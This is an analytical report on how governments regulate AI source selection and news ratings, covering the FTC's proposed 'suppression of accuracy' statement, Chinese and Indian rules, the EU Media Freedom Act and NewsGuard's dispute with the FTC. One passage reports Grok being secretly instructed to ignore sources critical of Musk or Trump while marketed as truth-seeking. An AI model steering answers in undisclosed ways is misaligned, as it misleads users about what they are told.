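Developers have little reason to let outsiders check how their models choose sources, but a government could make them. It could also go much further. Governments can take three roles, which give officials very different amounts of power:

- Judging accuracy: officials decide which sources or AI answers are accurate.
- Approving the judges: the law decides whose judgement counts and leaves the verdicts to those bodies.
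- Policing claims: officials punish companies that lie about how they work, for example by advertising a check on sources that they never carry out.

A single rule can combine these roles. The main American proposal looks like a rule about false claims, but its critics say it would make a federal agency a judge of accuracy.

### The FTC's theory of deception

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. The law firm Steptoe sets out the FTC's argument, which has four steps:

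1. AI companies market their systems as giving the best answers the technology allows.
2. Consumers therefore expect a system to aim for accuracy, unless the company tells them otherwise.
3. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other goal, without saying so, misleads those consumers.
4. It is therefore probably breaking Section 5, whatever its motive.

The theory doesn't cover honest mistakes, including false statements caused by a model's technical limits. The FTC's example of steering is a company that secretly trains a model to change its factual answers to correct what the company believes are "historical injustices". According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC did not name any company as a target or define where ordinary safety training ends and ideological steering begins.

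Disclosure would usually make steering lawful. A company could pursue another goal if it clearly told users that its system was "designed to produce outputs that prioritize certain objectives over what users request", in the words Steptoe quotes. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, adds that a company could not bury this notice in its terms of service. The more a system departed from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be.

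Moriarty (2026), a former FTC adviser, argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the theory would let the FTC police only claims about AI models, not claims in the models' output. Moriarty points out that a company could build a left-wing chatbot as long as it didn't suggest that the chatbot was anything else.

But the FTC also holds that AI companies implicitly promise accuracy and neutrality, so a company could break a promise it never stated. Internal documents might prove a blatant breach, such as an instruction to give false dates. In most disputes, though, the developer would reply that its choices made the answers more accurate, and the FTC would have to decide whether they did.

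### The presidential orders behind the statement

President Trump ordered the statement in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC missed the deadline by almost four months.

The order's main target was Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, which the state has since replaced with a narrower one. The FTC argues that a state cannot require a company to deceive its customers. This is a weak reason to set the law aside because, as Moriarty notes, a company could obey both governments by disclosing what it had changed. The joint comment by three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), adds that the new Colorado law covers systems used for important decisions in areas such as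 jobs, housing and loans. The law has little to do with how a chatbot answers a question about history.

Trump signed an earlier order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. It covers the AI that federal agencies buy and lists ideas his administration objects to, including critical race theory and unconscious bias. In June 2026 the government proposed a purchasing rule that would require contractors' language models to be truthful, neutral and nonpartisan, and to express uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

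A government can reasonably choose what it buys, and the three groups accept that the order may well be lawful as a purchasing rule. They object to the FTC applying similar ideas to the products everyone else uses. The purchasing rule could also support the deception theory, because a company that promised neutrality to win a contract would have made the kind of claim the FTC wants to enforce. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a technology policy think tank, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue that the FTC could not base a case on promises the government itself had required.

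On 31 August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as "proposed" and gave no effective date. The FTC (2026) had approved its publication by two votes to none and taken comments until 31 July. Even a final version would only be guidance, and a policy statement is normally the least binding kind an agency issues, as the law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). But an FTC investigation is expensive, so a company might change its chatbot just to avoid one.

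### Could following a source rating count as steering?

Neither the FTC's announcement nor the comments from TechFreedom mention outside source ratings, so the effect on those ratings must be inferred. The FTC's theory seems to depend on what a company tells its users and why it uses the ratings.

| What the company tells users | What it does | Likely result under the FTC's theory |
|---|---|---|
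| It ranks sources by a named firm's scores | Ranks them that way | Not deceptive |
| Its answers are accurate | Uses the scores because its own tests show that they reduce errors | Probably not deceptive, since the goal is still accuracy |
| Its answers are accurate | Uses the scores to please advertisers, knowing that they don't reduce errors | Probably deceptive |
| It uses no outside ratings | Uses them | Deceptive, even under the ordinary rules |

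The second case is harder because right-leaning outlets get lower reliability scores on average, and nobody has settled how much of the gap reflects their accuracy. If the FTC blamed the gap on the raters' politics, it could treat the same chatbot as a case of hidden ideological steering. This is plausible because the agency is already in a legal fight with NewsGuard.

The FTC has also applied similar reasoning to a company's choice of news. In February 2026 it warned Apple News that its selection of stories could deceive users, according to Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño's (2026) *Public Comment* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A chatbot that picks sources for an answer does much the same thing as Apple's editors.

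A cautious developer would therefore tell users which ratings it relies on. This disclosure would be factual, and users could look up the rater. But under the notice the FTC describes, the developer would have to tell users that its system puts other goals ahead of what they asked for. A developer that adopted the ratings to make answers more accurate would consider that statement false.

### Arguments for and against the statement

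The best argument for the FTC's approach is that users can't see the steering for themselves. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a supportive comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, cites Pew Research Center research on Google's AI summaries. People clicked on a source cited in a summary only 1% of the time. A reader who never looks at the sources is unlikely to notice that a whole group of them is missing.

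FDD wants the FTC to go further and treat undisclosed reliance on hostile governments' media as a deceptive omission. A chatbot whose answer relied heavily on Russian state outlets would have to say so. FDD argues, correctly, that this wouldn't require anyone to decide whether the information was true. That is an advantage, because it is much easier to establish who controls an outlet than how accurate it is. But someone would still have to decide which governments are hostile. FDD's examples of states that use propaganda to influence AI systems include Turkey, a NATO member, alongside Russia, China and Iran.

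The critics' central objection is that the FTC can't enforce a promise of accuracy without deciding what is accurate. To do that, Szóka and colleagues say, it would have to determine "which sources are reputable". They point out that in 2004 the agency's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced", was deceptive, because he saw no way to do so without evaluating the news itself.

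They also describe a case that shows how far the government has been allowed to go until now. The FTC sued the publisher of a book about diabetes. The court let the agency challenge an advertisement that called the book's method "scientifically proven" to reverse the disease in 28 days, because there was no evidence that anyone had tested it. But the court refused to rule on whether the book's medical theories were sound. By that standard, the FTC could act against a developer that invented a test result, but not against one whose chatbot favored newspapers the agency considered unreliable.

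The FTC has little evidence about what users expect. It says that more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI answers without checking them. Szóka and colleagues trace this claim to Anthropic's finding that 8.7% of users checked important facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. That figure measures how many people checked, not what they believed about the chatbot's neutrality. Some may have been too busy to check, and others may have checked somewhere else.

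Inserra and colleagues mainly ask how FTC officials applying the standard would tell a political distortion from an ordinary error, or from a one-sided answer that the evidence supports. Americans disagree about immigration, guns and race, so any answer on these subjects will fall short of what some large group expects. Inserra and colleagues also warn that a later FTC with different politics could use the same power against different companies. For instance, a developer whose model stresses the biological side of sex and gender might satisfy this administration but not the next.

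Cato opposes the FTC's policy statement even though it agrees with the FTC that state laws like Colorado's threaten free speech. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, whose politics are very different from Cato's, went further and asked the FTC to withdraw the statement in *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), a letter that eight other organisations also signed.

Szóka and colleagues are less convincing when they say that the market will solve the problem because users can compare chatbots. Comparison helps only users who already suspect that an answer is slanted, and it fails if every chatbot uses the same rating. The three digital rights groups suggest a better alternative, in which the law could require companies to disclose facts, such as the sources of their training data or the standing instructions they give a model, without making them declare an ideology.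 Courts might accept this more readily, and it would still expose a good deal of hidden steering.

### China's limit on unlawful sources

China's government openly decides what AI systems may learn from. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers to use lawful sources and to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. They also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

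In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that turned this into a test for sources. Before collecting from a source, the developer assesses its content and must not collect from it if more than 5% is illegal or harmful. The developer checks again after collection and discards data that fails the same test. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, built on this document and took effect in November 2025.

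The test works like a source rating with a pass mark. A developer that checks 1,000 pages from a website and finds 60 unlawful ones can't use the other 940 either. This limit would be defensible if "unlawful" covered only things like fraud or child abuse, but in China it also covers content that harms the nation's honour or undermines its unity. An accurate history of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square could count towards the 5% limit, while false economic figures in a state newspaper probably wouldn't.

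Officials don't have to review each website. They can leave developers to count the violations because officials define what a violation is and can refuse to let a service operate. A developer who is unsure about a source therefore has a strong reason to leave it out. The rules require data to be both truthful and politically acceptable, and when these requirements conflict, a developer is far more likely to get into trouble for politically unacceptable data than for false data.

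### India's fact-check unit

India's government tried to take on the same role, but only for news about itself. In April 2023 it amended its rules for online platforms so that an official fact-check unit could identify posts about "any business of the Central Government" as fake, false or misleading. The unit could not delete posts, but a platform that left up a flagged post risked losing its legal protection against claims over what users publish. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court.

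Two judges disagreed about the amendment in January 2024. Justice Gautam Patel would have struck it down, partly because it let the government decide disputes about its own conduct. Justice Neela Gokhale would have upheld it, reasoning that officials aren't biased merely because the government appointed them, and that anyone who disagreed with the unit could still go to court.

A third judge, Justice Atul Chandurkar, settled the matter against the government in September 2024. He gave several reasons:

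- The rules did not define "fake, false or misleading", so nobody could tell in advance what they covered.
- India's constitution lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech, and falsehood alone is not among them.
- Citizens have no "right to the truth" that obliges the state to make sure they see only information it has verified.
- The government would be the judge in its own cause.
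- The same report could be acceptable in a printed newspaper and a legal risk online.
- Platforms would remove lawful posts to protect themselves.

Gokhale's point about the courts is the best defence of the unit, but Gokhale underestimates the incentives. A platform with hundreds of millions of posts gains almost nothing from defending one of them, and the person who wrote it may not have the money or time to sue, so platforms would have taken down most disputed posts.

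After the ruling, a government can still answer its critics. A ministry can publish its figures and say that a newspaper got them wrong, and it often knows its own work better than anyone else. A chatbot can cite that reply. But under the amendment, a platform that wasn't persuaded by the ministry would have faced legal consequences.

### Approving the judges: the European Media Freedom Act

The European Media Freedom Act mostly keeps officials away from individual stories. Its Article 18 covers very large online platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Each platform must give news outlets and other media a way to declare that:

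- they are media providers and publish details of who owns them
- they are editorially independent of governments, political parties and non-EU states
- they answer to a media regulator, or follow a widely recognised system of self-regulation, such as a press council's code
- they do not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control.

The outlet declares its own standing, and the platform decides whether to accept the declaration. If the platform reasonably doubts that a regulator or press council oversees the outlet, it must ask that body for confirmation. The law therefore determines who can vouch for an outlet's standing, but nobody in this process has to confirm that its stories are accurate.

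Acceptance brings a modest benefit. The platform must give the outlet its reasons and 24 hours to reply, or less in a crisis, before it suspends the outlet's content or makes it less visible for breaking the platform's terms. The platform can then go ahead even if the outlet objects. The duty to wait doesn't apply to illegal content or to measures that other EU rules require, such as those protecting children.

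This privilege is smaller than the Journalism Trust Initiative's account suggests, and an outlet without the Initiative's certificate can still qualify for it through a regulator or a press council. The Act's preamble mentions the Initiative's standard as something platforms can consult.

Article 18 would probably do little for an outlet that chatbots don't cite. It applies to platforms, not search engines, and leaving a newspaper out of a chatbot's answer doesn't suspend anything the newspaper posted. Lawmakers could extend the idea by requiring AI developers to warn an established outlet before excluding it from search results altogether.

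Approving the judges also works only if they are independent. In Hungary under Viktor Orbán, the governing party's nominees filled every seat on the Media Council, the country's broadcasting regulator. Such a regulator could readily and truthfully confirm that it oversees a loyal propaganda channel. The channel's claim to be independent of the government would rest on its own word unless the platform was willing to challenge it. But a good local website that no regulator or press council oversees could not honestly make the full declaration.

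The duty began to apply on 8 August 2025, while the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the declarations. Platforms must publish yearly figures on how many declarations they reject and how often they restrict content from outlets whose declarations they accepted. A platform could report very few restrictions by accepting very few outlets, so the two figures need to be read together. It would also be useful to know how often platforms drop a planned restriction after hearing from the outlet, because if they almost never do, the 24 hours have little effect on their decisions.

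### Policing false claims about the process

The FTC has a better record when it sticks to claims it can test. The joint comment lists several such cases and calls them the correct use of Section 5. In one, Workado had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC, independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general writing. In another, DoNotPay had claimed that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. In both cases, the FTC only had to compare the company's claims with the product's performance, which didn't require a theory of truth.

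The same approach would suit source ratings. A regulator could act against a developer that falsely claimed to use a rater's scores, or an outlet that displayed an expired certificate. It could also act against a rating firm that said politics played no part in its scores while telling analysts to mark down conservative sites. Emails, contracts and software records could prove each of these violations, so officials would not need to decide whether any outlet deserved its score.

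Grok is a real example. xAI markets it as "truth-seeking", but in 2025 Grok was instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. A regulator could ask whether that instruction made the marketing misleading without ruling on whether the accusation was true. Szóka and colleagues would object that "truth-seeking" is too vague to be a promise. Still, the instruction is among the clearest known cases of hidden steering away from certain sources. According to the joint comment, the FTC has never investigated xAI over other episodes in which Grok's answers were apparently steered.

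When regulators police claims, a company can avoid trouble by saying very little. A developer that calls its chatbot "helpful" and never mentions sources has made no testable claim. Stricter enforcement might even persuade careful companies to stop describing their methods. A legislature could prevent this by requiring developers to state a few specific facts about how they select sources, which regulators could then check.

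### What elections add, and what they put at risk

Voters can remove an elected government, which gives its decisions some of the input legitimacy that NewsGuard and the Journalism Trust Initiative lack. Unlike a rating firm, a government can also bind every developer, including those that would never volunteer for an audit.

How much legitimacy a rule gets from this depends on who made it. A law that an elected parliament has debated in public has a stronger claim than a statement that two appointed commissioners approved. In the American case, Moriarty recalls that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove from a bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The December order was then meant to find ways to override such laws without Congress.

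The risk is greatest when the news is about officials themselves. The joint comment gives two American examples. The White House has described the 2020 presidential election as "rigged and stolen", although Joe Biden won it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, now says that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. If a regulator measured accuracy against official statements, it could mark a chatbot wrong for correctly answering a question on either subject.

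AI systems may be especially exposed to this because the models Schuster and colleagues tested already ranked government agencies above other kinds of sources overall. A rule that rewarded agreement with officials would strengthen that preference.

Rating firms have interests too, but a user who distrusts NewsGuard can ignore it, and an outlet can criticise it without fearing a fine. Governments can also make their own errors hard to discover. People can vote out a dishonest minister only if they learn what the minister did, and they increasingly ask chatbots for the news. If a government decides which reports about itself those chatbots may use, it interferes with the elections that are supposed to give it the right to decide.

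## Independence from clients, rated outlets and governments

A certifier is independent if those who gain or lose from its judgements can't control or pressure it. Customers and rated outlets can put pressure on the companies that rate news sources, and so can a government that doesn't rate sources itself. Few certifiers are fully independent, so it is more useful to ask who could reward or punish a certifier and what conclusion each would prefer.

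Outsiders can rarely check thousands of scores, but they can often find out who pays for them. Independence is therefore a useful sign of fair ratings, though not a guarantee, since a self-funded rater with no clients could still be prejudiced and one that depends on a single customer could get every score right.

### Who pays, and what the payer wants

| Who pays | Example | What the certifier may be tempted to do |
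|---|---|---|
| The rated party | An outlet that hires its own auditor under the Journalism Trust Initiative | Be lenient, so that the outlet comes back |
| Users of the rating | Advertisers and AI developers that license NewsGuard's data | Be as strict or as lenient as clients prefer |
| A platform | Meta, which pays fact-checkers | Avoid conclusions that embarrass the platform |
| The public, through taxes or donations | A government or foundation grant | Avoid upsetting whoever renews the grant |

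Raters paid by their users seem to have the fewest conflicts of interest, because users want accurate ratings, but some mistakes hurt users more than others. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) cites an industry figure that the average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000 websites. If a rater wrongly excludes one good newspaper, the advertiser loses one site in 44,000 and will probably never notice. An advertisement on a propaganda site is far more embarrassing. In 2019, according to NewsGuard, the insurer GEICO was unintentionally the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, which the Kremlin controls.

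Such a client would prefer a rater that is too strict to one that is too lenient. AI developers are in a similar position, because a chatbot usually gets more press coverage for repeating a hoax than for omitting a good local newspaper. There is no evidence that NewsGuard has lowered scores for this reason. If its clients do influence it, they are more likely to make it too strict, whereas payment by the rated party encourages leniency.

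Public funding frees a certifier from commercial clients, but a minister or a foundation then decides whether the money continues. A grant fixed for ten years protects the certifier's independence better than one that comes up for renewal every year.

### What went wrong with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have tried two of these arrangements. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. The economist Lawrence White suggests photocopiers were one reason, because investors could now get copies of the ratings without paying. Website raters have a similar problem when chatbots repeat their published verdicts.

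Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974, which made it possible to measure the effect of the change. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings on average. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match. The increase came in bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where an agency had most to gain from being generous. The study doesn't show that the earlier, stricter ratings were more accurate, but it is good evidence that who paid affected the ratings.

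The conflict did much more damage in the market for mortgage securities. Banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and needed the top grade, AAA, to sell them to cautious investors. A few banks brought the agencies most of this business and could take it to a rival agency. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's revenue from rating such complex products had grown from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, or 44% of its total. In 2006 Moody's gave an AAA grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them. The agencies' models also contributed to the faulty grades, because they greatly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide.

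Ratings can be inflated even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have a 20% chance of mistakenly giving a mediocre bond the top grade. If the issuer consults all three and publishes only the best result, the chance of an undeserved top grade is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An AI developer that commissioned three private audits of its chatbot and published only the most flattering one would benefit in the same way.

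After the crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, wrote detailed rules. The main changes were:

- Sales staff can't take part in deciding ratings.
- At least half of an agency's directors must be independent, and their pay can't depend on how well the business does.
- If an analyst leaves to work for a company they helped rate, the agency must check whether the prospect of the job influenced the rating.
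- The SEC inspects every registered agency each year.
- Federal regulators had to remove credit ratings from many of their own rules, so that fewer investors had to rely on them.

Issuers still pay for most credit ratings. Congress considered having an independent board assign an agency to each complex security, so that issuers couldn't choose who rated them. It settled for asking the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. The reforms limit how the conflict of interest can affect a rating but don't remove it.

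S&P also had a dispute with the government that resembles NewsGuard's. It downgraded US government debt in August 2011, and in February 2013 the Justice Department sued it over its mortgage ratings. S&P called the lawsuit retaliation for the downgrade, but retracted that accusation in 2015 as part of a settlement in which it agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government and the states. When a rater may have done something wrong, outsiders can find it very hard to tell punishment from ordinary law enforcement.

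### NewsGuard and the companies it tests

News outlets don't pay NewsGuard to rate them, and they can't choose a more generous analyst. This avoids the conflict of interest that damaged the credit rating agencies. NewsGuard also earns nothing when an outlet complains about a bad score.

NewsGuard has more potential conflicts of interest with AI companies. It supplies them with data, tests their chatbots and has competed with them since launching its own AI news product in 2026.

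When NewsGuard publishes alarming test results, it advertises the data it sells to prevent such failures, but a developer that has already bought the data may expect a good result. The test questions also come from the catalogue of false claims that NewsGuard licenses. Suppose a client's chatbot fails 10% of the time and a non-client's fails 30%. Those percentages alone can't show whether the data made the client's chatbot more accurate in general, whether it only supplied the answers to this test, or whether NewsGuard graded its client leniently.

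NewsGuard's own news product gives it another possible conflict of interest, because people who lose confidence in ChatGPT are potential customers. The product may also make NewsGuard more reluctant to fail a popular publisher whose articles it needs. No published evidence shows that the product has influenced NewsGuard's chatbot tests or publisher ratings. An outside organisation could remove most of the doubt by choosing the test questions and grading the answers, and NewsGuard could keep all its businesses.

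Investors are another source of influence. Publicis, a French advertising group, led NewsGuard's first funding round in 2018. NewsGuard says its investors have no role in the ratings.

Fact-checkers who work for Meta risk losing it as a client, as those in the United States did in 2025. A fact-checker that gets 60% of its income from Meta and spends everything it earns would have to cut its spending by 60% if it lost the contract. If it had 20 equal clients, losing one would mean a 5% cut. Dependence on Meta can therefore make a fact-checker careful about criticising the company, even if nobody there makes a threat. Fact-checkers did criticise Meta loudly when it ended the American programme, but by then those in the United States had little Meta income left to risk.

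### From the demand for records to the appeals court

In November 2024, before the FTC took any formal step against NewsGuard, Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, a British rater, had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. In December he called for an investigation. Donald Trump made him chairman in January 2025.

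On 20 May 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena. It had 31 parts and covered the period since January 2018, the year NewsGuard started. The FTC asked who NewsGuard's customers were, how it developed its ratings, what it had told clients and how much money it made. According to NewsGuard, the demand also covered reporters' notes. The company gave the FTC 41,183 pages of documents over the following months.

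Meanwhile, the FTC was reviewing a merger between Omnicom and Interpublic, two large advertising companies that together would become the world's largest buyer of advertising space. In June 2025, the FTC proposed to allow the merger if the new company agreed not to steer clients' advertising according to publishers' "political or ideological viewpoints". NewsGuard says this condition wouldn't have affected it, because it scores journalistic practices, not politics.

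Newsmax, which NewsGuard scores low, made the same observation and objected. In a 14-page comment to the FTC, it mentioned NewsGuard more than a dozen times and asked for a rule under which Omnicom could "no longer use biased rating organizations, fact checkers, and other third parties" to censor news outlets. In September the FTC issued a final order that widened the definition of "political or ideological viewpoints" to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

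The FTC confirms that it revised the wording after reading comments that asked for the change, including one from GB News, a British channel. NewsGuard's claim that only Newsmax and groups Newsmax funds had asked for it is therefore not quite right. Newsmax couldn't buy a better score from NewsGuard, so it lobbied for a rule that would make the score less useful. It was entitled to lobby, but a regulator threatens the rater's independence when it grants such a request because it shares the outlet's dislike of the rater.

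NewsGuard petitioned the FTC in January 2026 to cancel the agency's civil investigative demand, then sued the agency on 6 February. Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* rejected the petition on 6 March. The only other commissioner had recused himself, so Ferguson alone decided whether the agency had retaliated under his leadership. His ruling therefore carries little weight as an independent finding, although agencies normally hear such petitions first and the FTC would have needed a court order to enforce the demand.

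In April the FTC settled with three more advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, and then withdrew its demand to NewsGuard. It told the court that the settlements had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made its situation worse, because they extended restrictions like Omnicom's to three more of the companies through which it reached advertisers.

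Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have protected NewsGuard while the case continued. NewsGuard's lawyer told the Tracker that Friedrich had found no irreparable harm, or harm that a later victory couldn't put right. At a hearing described in Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*, she also doubted that the demand was an enforcement action NewsGuard could challenge. She left the company free to ask again, but it appealed immediately.

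Perlman (2026) reports in *NewsGuard Wants Appeal Over FTC 'Retaliation' Fast-Tracked* that NewsGuard asked in May for a quicker hearing of its appeal. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case on 6 October. NewsGuard's lawyer, Robert Corn-Revere, argued that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones", according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360 reports that the judges pressed him on what harm the investigation and the merger order had caused. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

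### The FTC's case against the advertising agencies

The FTC's antitrust theory doesn't depend on whether NewsGuard's ratings are politically biased. A company can generally refuse to advertise on a website, and an agency can recommend a rater to its clients. But competitors break antitrust law if they agree among themselves to restrict competition. The FTC says the largest agencies did this from 2018, and its argument runs as follows:

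1. Agencies normally compete for clients partly by offering different ways to keep advertisements away from unsuitable websites.
2. Through two trade bodies, they agreed on a shared minimum standard, the "Brand Safety Floor", which covered "misinformation".
3. Advertisers could then no longer get a truly different standard by switching agencies.
4. Websites below the floor risked losing advertising from all of the agencies at once.

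This complaint is serious because a website that six agencies judge separately can lose favour with one and still earn money through the other five. A shared floor removes that chance, as would a single rating used by every chatbot. However, if each agency had independently decided that NewsGuard was the best rater, there would have been no unlawful agreement, even though the website would have suffered just as much.

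The FTC hasn't had to prove that an agreement existed, because the companies settled. WPP, Publicis and Dentsu accepted orders when the FTC filed its complaint, and Havas accepted a similar one later in 2026. Eight states joined the cases against these four companies, and a federal court in Texas approved the settlements. The FTC also has orders covering Omnicom and Interpublic, the other two members of what it calls the "Big Six". But companies settle for many reasons, and Omnicom needed the FTC's approval for its merger.

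The complaint against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu accuses NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index of using the misinformation label to deprive disfavoured political views of income, but neither is a defendant. NewsGuard says it has less than 0.1% of the market for tools that protect advertisers' reputations. That share makes it unlikely that most advertisers relied on NewsGuard, although a small company could in theory supply a list that everyone uses.

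The orders still let agencies take political or ideological viewpoints into account when a client tells them to, according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*. NewsGuard's talk of a "blacklist" tends to obscure this exception. An airline that wants to avoid every site NewsGuard scores below 60 can ask its agency to do so. This answers part of the free-speech objection, since each advertiser can still make its own choice.

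The exception is narrower in practice, because advertisers hire agencies so that they don't have to think about 44,000 websites. An airline that has never heard of NewsGuard won't ask for its ratings, and the agency can't apply them by default. NewsGuard also says that one long-standing client declined to renew its contract after the Omnicom order, citing "recent developments" that called for caution. Companies that the order doesn't cover may also avoid NewsGuard.

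The wider definition is the hardest part to defend because it treats any judgement of accuracy as a political viewpoint. The FTC reasonably worried that an agency could evade a ban on political discrimination by calling every conservative site "misinformation". But under the orders, an agency needs a client's instruction to steer advertisements away from a site for inventing stories, just as it does to avoid one for supporting Trump. A rater can't escape the restriction by becoming more accurate or more even-handed.

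### Was it retaliation?

To prove unconstitutional retaliation, NewsGuard has to show that the First Amendment protects what it published, that the FTC did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that its speech caused the FTC to act. In his order, Ferguson assumes for the sake of argument that some of NewsGuard's work is protected, but he disputes the other two points.

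On deterrence, the order notes that NewsGuard hadn't changed what it published in the nine months since the demand. NewsGuard's legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from advertising services, but every company that receives such a demand has to pay lawyers. This argument works best against a rater that refuses to be intimidated, whereas the legal test is whether an ordinary person would be deterred. An ordinary company might well drop a product if defending it cost more than a quarter of what the product earned.

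The FTC says it had 17 demands outstanding in the same investigation, including some to advertising agencies and trade associations that don't rate news. This is its best evidence that the investigation was about advertising. But the order goes too far in saying that the other recipients "did not engage in the same speech as NewsGuard". The Global Disinformation Index also rates news sites, and a footnote in the order cites a congressional report that describes it as a news ranking organisation like NewsGuard.

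NewsGuard relies mainly on Ferguson's own words. Before he became chairman, he complained that the company "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. That is an objection to its opinions and has little to do with competition between advertising agencies. NewsGuard also quotes an April 2025 talk in which he said that regulators can investigate and "cost you a lot of money", so the easiest course is "Do what we say". The quotation is very damaging if he was describing his own plans, as NewsGuard believes, but less so if he meant regulators' power in general.

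The most relevant Supreme Court decision is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights, said that a New York financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its political views. The Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. Officials can criticise a group freely, but they can't use their power over other companies to punish or suppress its speech. NewsGuard says its own case follows the same pattern, with advertising agencies in place of the insurers.

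The FTC can argue that it was dealing with a real antitrust problem. That might not be enough, because some of the insurance in *Vullo* was unlawful, and the Court said this didn't protect the regulator from the First Amendment claim. But the Court decided only whether the NRA's allegations, if true, described a violation. NewsGuard still has to prove that the FTC acted because of its ratings.

Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, had more success with a similar claim. In November 2023 it reported that X was showing major brands' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. The FTC sent Media Matters a demand on the same day as NewsGuard's. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". In October the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending her order. MediaPost's *Court Preserves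 Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters* quotes the majority's caution that it was ruling at an "early stage" on "unique and (thus far) undisputed facts".

The full appeal went badly for the FTC at a hearing in April 2026. Its lawyer argued that Media Matters had partly harmed itself, because the demand was confidential until the group challenged it in court. Judge Patricia Millett was unconvinced, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Close to Settlements in Ad Boycott Probe, Lawyer Says* (2026). If the lawyer were right, an organisation could avoid harm only by keeping quiet about government pressure.

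Within days the FTC withdrew that demand too. In May the two sides settled, and the FTC agreed never to send Media Matters a substantially similar demand. Media Matters (2026) calls this a "complete and total victory", and for Media Matters it nearly was. But the settlement also ended the appeal before the D.C. Circuit could issue a full ruling that would have bound the FTC in NewsGuard's case. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) notes that in October the judges had left the FTC free to show that it would have sent the demand anyway.

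The same month, another Washington judge paused FTC investigations of two medical groups that support gender-affirming care. He found that both groups would probably succeed in showing retaliation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026). These rulings make NewsGuard's accusation more believable, though each depends on its own evidence. According to NewsGuard's lawyer, Judge Friedrich refused the injunction for lack of irreparable harm, so her decision doesn't contradict them. If the D.C. Circuit upholds her decision on that ground, it will not have decided whether the FTC retaliated.

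Some American courts let journalists withhold material they gathered to inform the public. Ferguson says NewsGuard can't claim this protection because it licenses its ratings privately for a fee, and he cites a 2002 ruling against a credit rating agency on similar grounds. If courts agree, raters that sell to users to avoid taking money from outlets will have less protection from the government. Ferguson's distinction between selling ratings privately and informing the public seems too sharp, since newspapers also charge their readers and anyone can subscribe to NewsGuard's browser extension.

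### Money from the Pentagon

Other critics worry that NewsGuard has been too close to the government. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, an office set up to counter foreign propaganda, gave NewsGuard $25,000 for a pilot project in 2020. In 2021 the Defense Department awarded the company a contract worth about $750,000 for work based on NewsGuard's catalogue of false claims.

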